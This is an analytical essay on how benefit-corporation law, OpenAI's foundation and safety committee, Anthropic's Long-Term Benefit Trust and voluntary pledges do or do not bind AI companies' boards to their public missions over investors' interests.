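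Under section 365(a), directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute sets no weights, so two directors can both balance these interests and reach opposite decisions. In the example, a director who counts outsiders' losses at half the value of shareholders' losses would delay the model, because half of $45 billion is more than $15 billion, while a director who counts them at a quarter would release it.

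Section 365(b) protects either decision. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The same subsection provides that the purpose clause creates no duty to the company's intended beneficiaries. Anthropic is meant to benefit humanity, but people cannot sue its directors for neglecting them as members of humanity. People harmed by a model can still sue the company for negligence or under consumer-protection law, as they could any other company.

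Section 365(c) further reduces directors' exposure to liability. Owning shares does not by itself give them a conflict of interest unless it would do so in an ordinary company, so a director whose shares gain value with each successful launch may count as disinterested. Delaware also lets companies free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. If directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors with this protection could therefore breach the balancing duty without owing damages.

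Section 366 requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years. The report must state the objectives the board has chosen for the public benefit, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, the facts about the company's results and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the report or use a third party's standard unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

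Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made it much easier to sue over its mission. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the listing cut the required holding from $20 billion in shares to $2 million.

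The commentator behind the site jeanne-s objects that the only people allowed to sue have strong financial reasons not to. That is true of most investors, but a well-funded campaign group could buy the $2 million of shares needed to bring a suit, which it would still have to win.

### The first court ruling

The first court ruling on the duties of a Delaware benefit corporation's directors came in July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students in the United States. In early 2025 it was running short of cash, and two of its lenders offered to rescue it in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The lenders' combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors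 approved the deal without one.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the company had sued, and Cook dismissed their claims under section 365(b). They had complained that the committee did not look hard enough for a better deal, but this concerned only the shareholders' money. To show that the directors were uninformed, they also needed to allege facts about the other interests. Cook treated the section's "sound judgment" condition as a ban on waste, which in Delaware means that a company received literally nothing for what it gave.

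Nobody in the case showed that the committee had thought about students. The plaintiffs eventually argued that it had done no balancing, but Cook replied that they had raised the point too late, had no facts to support it and could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing. The committee did not have to prove that it had weighed anything. The same rule would help a board that gave up profit for safety or one that gave up safety for profit.

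A better-prepared shareholder might get further. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), warns against reading too much into the ruling, because it was based on the complaint alone, the plaintiffs conceded a great deal, and a higher court may review it. Cook also left open whether judges should examine the reasonableness of the balance more closely when control of a company changes hands. Another law firm, Wachtell Lipton (2026), summarised the ruling by saying directors "can and must balance" the three interests. So far the courts have protected directors' freedom to strike that balance but have done very little to enforce their duty to do so.

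### A board that refuses a high bid

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows why the freedom to refuse a buyer could matter. Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Refusing him would still have breached their duties because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. If Twitter had been a benefit corporation, the directors could have considered what Musk would do with it. Under the later MPower ruling, they could probably also have refused without fear of liability.

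This freedom gives a board some defence against the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys a well-behaved company and makes it behave worse. But the defence works only while the directors want to use it and keep their seats. Shareholders who would rather have the money can elect other directors or vote to convert the company into an ordinary corporation. Delaware used to require a supermajority for conversion, but dropped the requirement in 2020.

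*How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) concludes that Twitter's leaders disregarded its employees and its long-professed mission when they negotiated the company's sale, and bargained only for the shareholders and themselves. An article in the National Law Review replies that this is unsurprising, given what Delaware law expects of an ordinary board. The reply weakens Twitter as evidence about benefit corporations, because the sale doesn't show whether the directors lacked the motive to protect the mission or only the legal permission.

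### A board that overrules its safety team

Suppose that the safety team of a listed benefit corporation tells the board that a model needs six more months of testing, and the board releases it the following week. The safety team cannot sue over the purpose clause, and neither can customers or anyone else the model might harm. A shareholder with $2 million in shares can sue, but would have to overcome section 365(b) and would probably fail. The team's warning would be bad publicity, but it would help the directors in court because it shows that they were informed. Owning shares in the company would not usually give them a conflict of interest. The release also brings in revenue, so it is not waste.

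The shareholder would have a better chance if the directors had never asked the safety team for its view. This gives a board a reason to hear the case for caution before it decides, which is a modest point in the statute's favour. Gibson Dunn advises boards to record that they considered all three interests. Such a record would give a future plaintiff something to inspect. It could also give a worried director an opening to argue for delay, but it does not oblige the other directors to agree.

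The statute would give a board that delayed the model the same legal protection as one that released it. It removes a legal threat to cautious directors but adds hardly any threat to reckless ones. The other pressures on directors favor release. Investors who lose money from a delay can vote against them, sell their shares or complain in public, while the people the delay would make safer have no vote and may never hear about it.

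A company can choose a stricter rule. OpenAI's charter requires its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Under that rule, a director could not cite the $15 billion to justify the release, but could still argue that releasing the model was best for humanity, perhaps because it would speed up medical research or because a less careful rival would otherwise release a similar model first.

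### xAI and the Nevada statute

Elon Musk's xAI chose Nevada, where the law is stricter in several respects. The chapter on *Benefit Corporations* in the Nevada Revised Statutes requires every such company to pursue a "general public benefit", in addition to any specific purpose it picks. The main differences from Delaware are these:

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Balance the interests of shareholders and affected people with the named benefit | Consider the effects on shareholders, staff, customers, society, the environment and the benefit purpose |
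| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website, using an outside standard |
| Who may sue over the purpose | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares if the company is listed | Holders of 2% of a class of shares, any director, the company itself and some others |
| Leaving the status | Ordinary shareholder vote | Two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares |

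A director's right to sue could matter for AI safety. In Nevada, a director who lost a board vote on releasing a model could take the dispute to court, even without owning shares. Nevada boards must also state in the annual report whether they think the company failed to pursue its purpose, and if so how. But no outsider has to audit the report, directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries, and a company that fails to create any public benefit pays no damages under the statute.

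These rules applied to xAI for only about a year. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, xAI registered as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation that April and quietly gave up the status in May 2024. Its stated purpose, to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment ...", was the statute's definition of general public benefit and did not mention AI. xAI described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024, and it was still claiming the status in court in May 2025, a year after giving it up.

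The two-thirds rule protects a minority of shareholders who want to keep the purpose, but it does not protect the public if the shareholders agree to drop it. xAI's change of status shows that a company can make a legal commitment to society and withdraw it 13 months later without the public's consent. One company's history cannot show how often this will happen, and the change is not evidence that xAI became less careful about safety in May 2024.

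### Whether directors use their freedom

Constituency statutes, an older type of law, provide better evidence than Twitter or xAI. Many American states have these statutes, which let the directors of ordinary companies consider the interests of employees, customers and communities. If directors wanted to protect these groups and lacked only permission, we would expect them to have done so where the statutes applied. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) conclude that the statutes failed to protect these groups. The explanation they find most plausible is that corporate leaders have incentives not to protect others beyond the point where it helps shareholders.

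Directors of benefit corporations must balance the interests, whereas constituency statutes only permit directors to do so. But a duty works much like a permission when few people can enforce it and courts apply it as leniently as Cook did. The failure of constituency statutes is therefore a reason to expect little from benefit status alone.

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) extends the argument to any system that relies on corporate leaders to look after people other than shareholders. Pay is a large part of the problem. A Jotwell review of Tallarita's work on AI notes that companies typically reward managers more for raising shareholder value than for anything else, and that attempts to tie pay to social goals have not worked well. Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that the approach does harm by making leaders less accountable to shareholders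 and raising false hopes that delay real reform. Section 365(b) fits the first part of that complaint, because it makes it harder for shareholders to hold directors to account and gives nobody else the power to do so.

This argument concerns the incentives of typical executives, and the founders of an AI company may not be typical. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them care less about the share price, though perhaps not about winning. If they do put safety first, the motive is their own, and the law would equally protect successors with different priorities.

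There is little direct evidence about how large benefit corporations behave, because there are so few of them. The listed ones include Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Veeva adopted the form in 2021, eight years after its listing, which shows that established companies can convert. The online marketplace Etsy decided against converting, and in 2017 cited legal uncertainty as one reason. These examples offer some evidence of how companies view the form, but little of what a board would do if caution cost the company billions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in La Nación that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

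### What a purpose clause is good for

The best argument for the benefit-corporation form is that it gives cautious directors legal protection. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. Such a board can delay a model for the public's sake without claiming that the delay will be profitable. Anthropic has warned investors in its listing documents that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favour.

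A public purpose may also help a company recruit and keep researchers who care about the social effects of their work, though it is unclear how much. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that even engineers who worry about AI risk may prefer a company that pays more or lets them work on the most advanced systems.

Defenders can also say that the clause gives employees, journalists and dissenting directors a standard to quote when the company seems to be putting revenue first. The company cannot easily reply that profit is its only aim. But a standard as broad as the benefit of humanity rarely settles a dispute about a particular model, and the board also decides how to measure progress towards it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, in which the company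 also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

Critics of the technology industry call public commitments "ethics washing" when they improve a company's image and help it avoid regulation without changing what it does. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly charge that benefit corporations can treat the public as a "mere pretext" while pursuing profit. Their greatest worry about unusual corporate structures in general is that regulators will relax. In court, xAI went on using the benefit-corporation label after dropping the duties, which is consistent with the charge but could also be a lawyer's mistake. Anthropic's warning to investors fits the charge less well, because a company that wanted only a better image would have little reason to tell shareholders that they might lose out.

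In an abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware designed the benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, while OpenAI used it to make profit legitimate in an organisation that already had a mission. The balancing duty requires directors of an ordinary company to consider the public's interests as well as investors', whereas in a former nonprofit it adds investors' interests to an existing public mission.

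In either case, the statute lets whoever holds the votes choose the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think who chooses directors matters much more than how the company's purpose is worded, and they see more promise in the separate bodies that OpenAI and Anthropic have set up to make that choice.

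## Who can put the mission before investors at OpenAI and Anthropic

A purpose clause states what a company is for, but it does little to help a director whom investors can replace for following it. Someone who wants to put the mission first needs the legal authority to overrule investors, and must be able to use it without losing their own seat or the staff and money the company needs to operate. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call people with such authority "mission guardians". OpenAI's guardians are the directors of a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic's are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

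Fried and Reiter argue that a company that appoints guardians must believe that it should be run partly for society's benefit, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to run it that way, and that guardians can represent society even though they answer only to themselves. The third belief is the most contested. OpenAI's guardians tested it in November 2023, when they dismissed the company's chief executive.

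### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the new arm could earn only a limited return, and OpenAI warned them that it might be wise to think of their money as a donation. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation and chose its own new members, which on paper gave it unusual freedom to ignore investors. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no vote on who ran the company.

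On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day.

The decision was reversed without a lawsuit. Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

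The threat was credible because Microsoft had the computing power, the money and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees. By the following Wednesday, the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The letter does not show why so many people signed. Some were loyal to Altman, and the board had given employees hardly any explanation for dismissing him. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The deal would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned.

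It is also unclear whether the directors were putting safety before profit. After the law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are partly compatible, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it.

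The episode is better evidence for a narrower claim, that legal authority alone does not guarantee a board control. OpenAI's directors had all the authority they needed, but they lost within five days because the staff and the largest partner could take the business elsewhere.

### How the foundation controls OpenAI now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, removed the limit on investors' returns, and gave the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares. The law does not let a charity simply hand its assets to investors, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the restructuring. Both asked for commitments in return.

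Under these undertakings, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so an investor who wants a bolder board has to persuade the foundation. The undertakings also include the mission-only rule for safety decisions described earlier.

The foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and sees the information its directors receive.

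This committee has an intermediate option that the directors lacked in 2023, when they had few choices between questioning Altman and dismissing him. Holding back one model for a few months is a smaller step than removing a popular chief executive. It gives staff less reason to quit and doesn't put the whole company at risk, so the committee is more likely to use this power.

The main weakness is that largely the same people sit on the foundation's board and the board of the company it oversees. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, were on both. The undertakings gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, one of them the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. Two directors can ask difficult questions but cannot outvote the rest. If the foundation's board saw the committee as an obstacle, it could presumably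 appoint different members.

The two attorneys general are the external overseers in this arrangement, since OpenAI cannot dismiss them. OpenAI must tell them in advance about significant changes to its governance, and they can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. But they do not choose the directors or test the models, so they are more likely to stop OpenAI from weakening the committee than to notice that the committee has approved a dangerous release. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 and that its charitable origins made this difficult.

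Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI who gave it tens of millions of dollars in its early years, tried to enforce its mission in court. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose for their own gain. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, which does not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises to him. Musk was also an awkward champion of the public interest because he owned a competitor. But if even a founder who funded the nonprofit can lose his claim by waiting too long, other outsiders have little prospect of enforcing its mission, and the job falls mainly to the two attorneys general.

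### Anthropic's trust and its founders

OpenAI inherited the guardians of its mission from its time as a nonprofit, whereas Anthropic chose to create its own. The powers of Anthropic's guardians come from the company's shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each. Those two shares largely determine who controls the company.

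The trust holds the Class T share. This share earns no profits and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five seats were filled in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

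The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, according to its announcement of Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026), so they lack the most obvious reason to favour profit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts whether they have the right expertise and says the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The four trustees have spent most of their careers in public health, foreign policy, economics and physics. They could understand a warning about a model, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to raise one.

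Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills three on its own, and the other shareholders fill three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (2026) explains that the trust also nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

Shortly before the listing, the directors chosen by the trust were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom an earlier class of investors had elected.

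Because of the condition on the seventh seat, the trust can be sure of only three of the board's seven votes, although press reports usually say that it "controls a majority of the board". Suppose the trustees want to delay a model by six months and the executives want to release it. Apart from a role in approving certain risk reports, the trustees have no general power to order the delay. They cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) points out. They have to act through the directors. If one of their three directors sides with the executives, they can replace that director. But if the seventh director sides with the executives, the trustees cannot respond without the committee's consent, and the board votes four to three for release.

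The trust's power helps put a founder in a position to influence that seventh seat. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires a company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

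An empty seat can also change the outcome of a board vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a charter rule, in force just before the listing, that let the chief executive break ties on the board. With the trust's fourth seat empty, the three directors elected by the trust could tie with the three elected by shareholders, and Dario Amodei would decide. If the listed company kept this rule, a dispute over the seventh director would favour management for as long as it lasted.

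The founders' power comes from the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote in most shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share, and each founder who remains in that company has one vote on how to use it. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share's voting power.

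The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. The seven founders together therefore have about 61% of the vote (50.1% plus seven times 1.6%), so public investors cannot outvote them. Anthropic told investors in the filing that Class A shareholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

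This protects the mission from impatient investors if the founders put it first. Seven people with equal votes may also check one another better than a single founder would. An opinion column on NDTV, *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* (2026), is sceptical because the seven share a strong belief in their company's special role and each was worth about $20 billion at the time of the listing. Former employees told the columnist that the company's view of existential risk was hard to contradict. A close-knit group may be slow to notice that racing ahead in the name of the mission also makes its members richer.

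The founders' special share disappears after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could hold control by deciding how to cast 50.1% of the vote.

After the share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a bidder to replace the board quickly. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the other share is gone, so its power could be greatest after the people who created it have left. He expects the trust to take over well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will become most dangerous.

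### Who can enforce the trust, and who can end it

The trustees might neglect their job, or the company might ignore their rights. Anthropic set up the trust to serve a purpose rather than particular people, so it has no beneficiaries who can go to court, as an heir can over a family trust. Someone else has to be able to enforce the trust agreement.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the trustees with a vote, Anthropic itself and the founders' holding company each have rights of their own. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own.

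It is far easier for shareholders to sue the directors for ignoring the mission than to sue over the trust that is supposed to guard it. A suit over the directors' balancing duty takes only $2 million of shares, while a suit over the trust takes 10% of the Class A stock. After the listing, Dario Amodei's personal stake of about 237 million shares came to 3.2% of that stock, which implies that 10% is around 740 million shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected just before the listing, those shares would cost about $65 billion.

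A few of the largest fund managers might together own enough shares, but they would have to want to spend years in court defending a body meant to limit their influence. In practice, enforcement depends on insiders. That may work when the trustees and the founders disagree, because each side can sue, but it helps little if they agree to let the trust become a formality.

The agreement can also change. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to agree on most amendments with the board or shareholders. But it included a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees whom investors can dismiss have a reason not to provoke them too much. Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch" and believe it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's.

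For years outsiders could not read the details. loops found that the charter in force in early October 2026 had no provision for overriding the trust, and inferred that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published the agreement with its S-1 later that month.

The power to end the trust appears to have survived the listing, but different people now hold it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which earn no profits and carry votes only on certain limited matters. Public investors seem to have lost the power to end the trust on their own, since their shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote.

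The change better protects the trust from investors who want faster growth, but it leaves the trust most vulnerable to the people it was meant to oversee. If the trustees tried to stop a release that both the founders and the staff favoured, the two groups could eventually overrule them. The trust therefore seems most useful when the founders are divided or the staff support the trustees.

### The case that guardians will do too little

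*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, predicts that the structures at both companies will fail to keep them from drifting towards profit. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from Hart and Zingales, but blames different people. Its argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures mainly to restrain shareholders.
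2. Both companies depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the money and computing power of large technology companies.
3. These staff and partners have large stakes in future profits.
4. They can use the company's dependence on them to push it towards profit, even when shareholders have little formal power.

The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". It argues that the founders limited investors' formal control but left the companies open to informal pressure from superstakeholders. The events of November 2023 fit this account well, since pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff helped return Sam Altman to his post as chief executive, an outcome investors had no votes to force.

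The first premise is largely correct for Anthropic, whose public shareholders have almost no control. It is less accurate for OpenAI's current structure, because the undertakings also restrain executives by letting a committee halt a release.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, provides new evidence for the second premise, reporting that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If missing a target could cost Anthropic money it was counting on, Google does not need a board seat to make a delay expensive. The same documents limit Amazon's stake to 12%, and both companies hold mainly non-voting shares. These limits address influence through voting, which is not this chapter's main concern.

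A company with plenty of cash can resist such pressure for longer. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before it raised more in the listing. It could probably afford to delay one model for six months. A delay of several years would be much harder because it has non-cancellable contracts for computing power.

The third premise needs more care, because people with a stake in profits don't necessarily care only about profits. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic employees' special votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most say over the trust have given up the most personal gain. But donors may still want their shares to be worth as much as possible, since a higher price means more money for the causes they support. Someone who thinks their donations will save lives could want this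 more strongly than someone saving for a house.

The directors whom the trust elects can have financial interests too. Hastings has a small number of shares, and a charitable fund that he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the listing. Liddell was interested in buying about $3 million worth. A trust whose own members have no stake may therefore rely on directors who do, although this does not show that either man would vote for a reckless release.

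The fourth premise relies heavily on one event. OpenAI's staff had several possible reasons to threaten to leave, and it is hard to know how many would have done so over a three-month delay that the board had explained properly. Staff could also strengthen a cautious guardian, because researchers who think their company has become careless can leave for a competitor, or tell a regulator or the press.

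The argument therefore gives good reason to expect constant pressure towards profit, but less reason to think guardians must always yield to it. Much depends on how large a sacrifice they ask for. They may win if they ask for a short delay and can point to a specific danger, but they will probably lose if they ask staff and partners to give up most of their expected wealth.

### The case that guardians may do too much

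Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little. Their own criticism is that guardians may also act rashly, harm investors and leave the mission worse off. They call this result "double trouble".

Investors cannot replace the guardians, so the guardians lose nothing when they make an expensive mistake. The company cannot correct this by paying them for good results, because nobody can measure the benefit to humanity the way accountants measure profit. Guardians with a mistaken or eccentric view of the mission may therefore act on it with little to stop them. If the cost is high enough, investors and managers will fight back and may undo whatever the guardians wanted to achieve.

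The main example is Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that the company would keep its own board, with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

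In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered those sales inconsistent with the mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, customers boycotted Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, an activist investor intervened, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Partly as a result of the directors' decision, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in 2022, before the old licence ran out.

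Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The dismissal put the whole value of the company at risk and cost most of the directors their seats, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to found companies that could compete with OpenAI. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.)

The Ben & Jerry's case is stronger evidence of harm to the mission than of harm to investors. The directors failed by their own standard. But the dispute may not have caused Unilever's fall in value during that period, because a company that sells soap and food around the world can lose value for many other reasons. The activist investor and the change of chief executive may also have had more to do with Unilever's general performance than with the dispute.

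It is less clear that the mission suffered at OpenAI. That depends on what would have happened if the directors had kept quiet. Altman would still have stayed, and some of the worried researchers might have left anyway. The companies those researchers founded may add to the race or to the world's research on safety. The directors lost their seats, and that loss matters, but directors who keep their seats by never using their power do little to protect the mission.

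A defender of guardians could also draw the opposite lesson from both cases, that guardians should have more power, or at least more ways to use it. Unilever defeated the Ben & Jerry's directors by arranging the Israeli sales without them, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft defeated OpenAI's directors. On this view, the mission suffered each time because the guardians were not powerful enough to make their decision last, which is close to the complaint in *Amoral Drift*.

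The two criticisms are compatible, however, because a guardian can have enough authority to start a fight but too little to win it, which may be the worst amount to have. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive with four votes but could not keep the company running without him. This suggests giving guardians smaller powers that they can use early. OpenAI's committee, for example, can halt a single release. Anthropic's trust can act mainly by replacing directors, which investors and staff would see as the start of a crisis.

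A kill switch reduces the risk of double trouble, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. It protects investors from a trustee who bravely puts the mission first as well as from a reckless one. At Anthropic, the founders and employees appear to have taken control of the switch since the paper came out, so it now reassures public investors less.

### How much three companies can show

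Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians have a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. They count Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as failures and say that Anthropic has so far avoided failure. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. The sample isn't random, because two of the companies make AI, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and knew its structure well.

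The count also depends on which companies are included. Foundations with a public mission control the American chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, both of which have outside investors and have lasted for decades. Fried and Reiter leave them out because their missions fit well with making money. That is reasonable, since a charity funded by chocolate profits benefits when the company sells more chocolate. But it suggests that the size of the conflict between mission and profit matters more than whether anyone is appointed to guard the mission. On this view, AI companies will have trouble mainly when safety and profit conflict.

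The comparison is also difficult because Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted 21 years before their public failure, while Anthropic created its trust only in 2023. The lack of public conflict at Anthropic could mean that the structure works, that the trustees have not yet opposed the founders on anything important, or that they settle their disputes in private, as Unilever and Ben & Jerry's used to do. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall.

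Their advice to regulators relies less on the count. They understand why a government that struggles to keep up with AI might welcome guardians inside the companies. But they predict that, after what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, few companies will choose to have guardians whom investors cannot remove. Guardians at only one or two companies would also do little good, because rivals without them, such as xAI or Meta, would rush to take any profitable opportunity the guarded companies gave up.

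## Voluntary pledges and what makes a promise binding

Mission guardians try to restrain a company from inside, but outsiders can also try to hold it to its public pledges. The largest AI companies have joined three prominent pledges since 2023. The third premise of the case for relying on companies is that they will keep such promises even when doing so becomes costly. Whether they do depends partly on the people who make the promise and partly on its terms.

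### When breaking a promise is costly

Suppose the company in the earlier example announces that it plans to delay its risky model by six months. This is a statement of intent, and the company wrongs nobody by changing its plan. If the company tells the public that it will delay the model, it has made a promise. Other people can rely on the delay and have grounds for complaint if the company releases the model early, but complaints may be all it faces. If it also signs a contract to pay $40 billion if it releases early, it has made a binding commitment, and others can rely on the delay without trusting its executives.

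AI companies and governments tend to call all three "commitments", which can make a pledge sound firmer than it is. For a company that cares only about its own money, a promise holds if

*q × F > g*

where *g* is what the company gains by breaking the promise, *q* is the chance that outsiders can prove the breach, and *F* is the penalty. In the example, the delay costs shareholders a net $15 billion, so the company gains that much by breaking its word. If outsiders have an even chance of proving the breach, a $20 billion penalty has an expected cost of only $10 billion, and the company releases the model. A $40 billion penalty has an expected cost of $20 billion, so the company waits.

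To bind a company like this, a promise has to meet four conditions:

1. Its terms are specific enough for an outsider to tell a breach from compliance.
2. Someone outside the company can check what the company did.
3. A breach brings a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain, even allowing for the chance of escaping it.
4. The company cannot withdraw or rewrite the promise on its own.

Vague terms and poor verification both make a breach harder to prove, which lowers *q*. The fourth condition is needed because a company could otherwise cancel its promise the day before releasing the model and not be in breach. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a licence, a large contract or the staff the company depends on.

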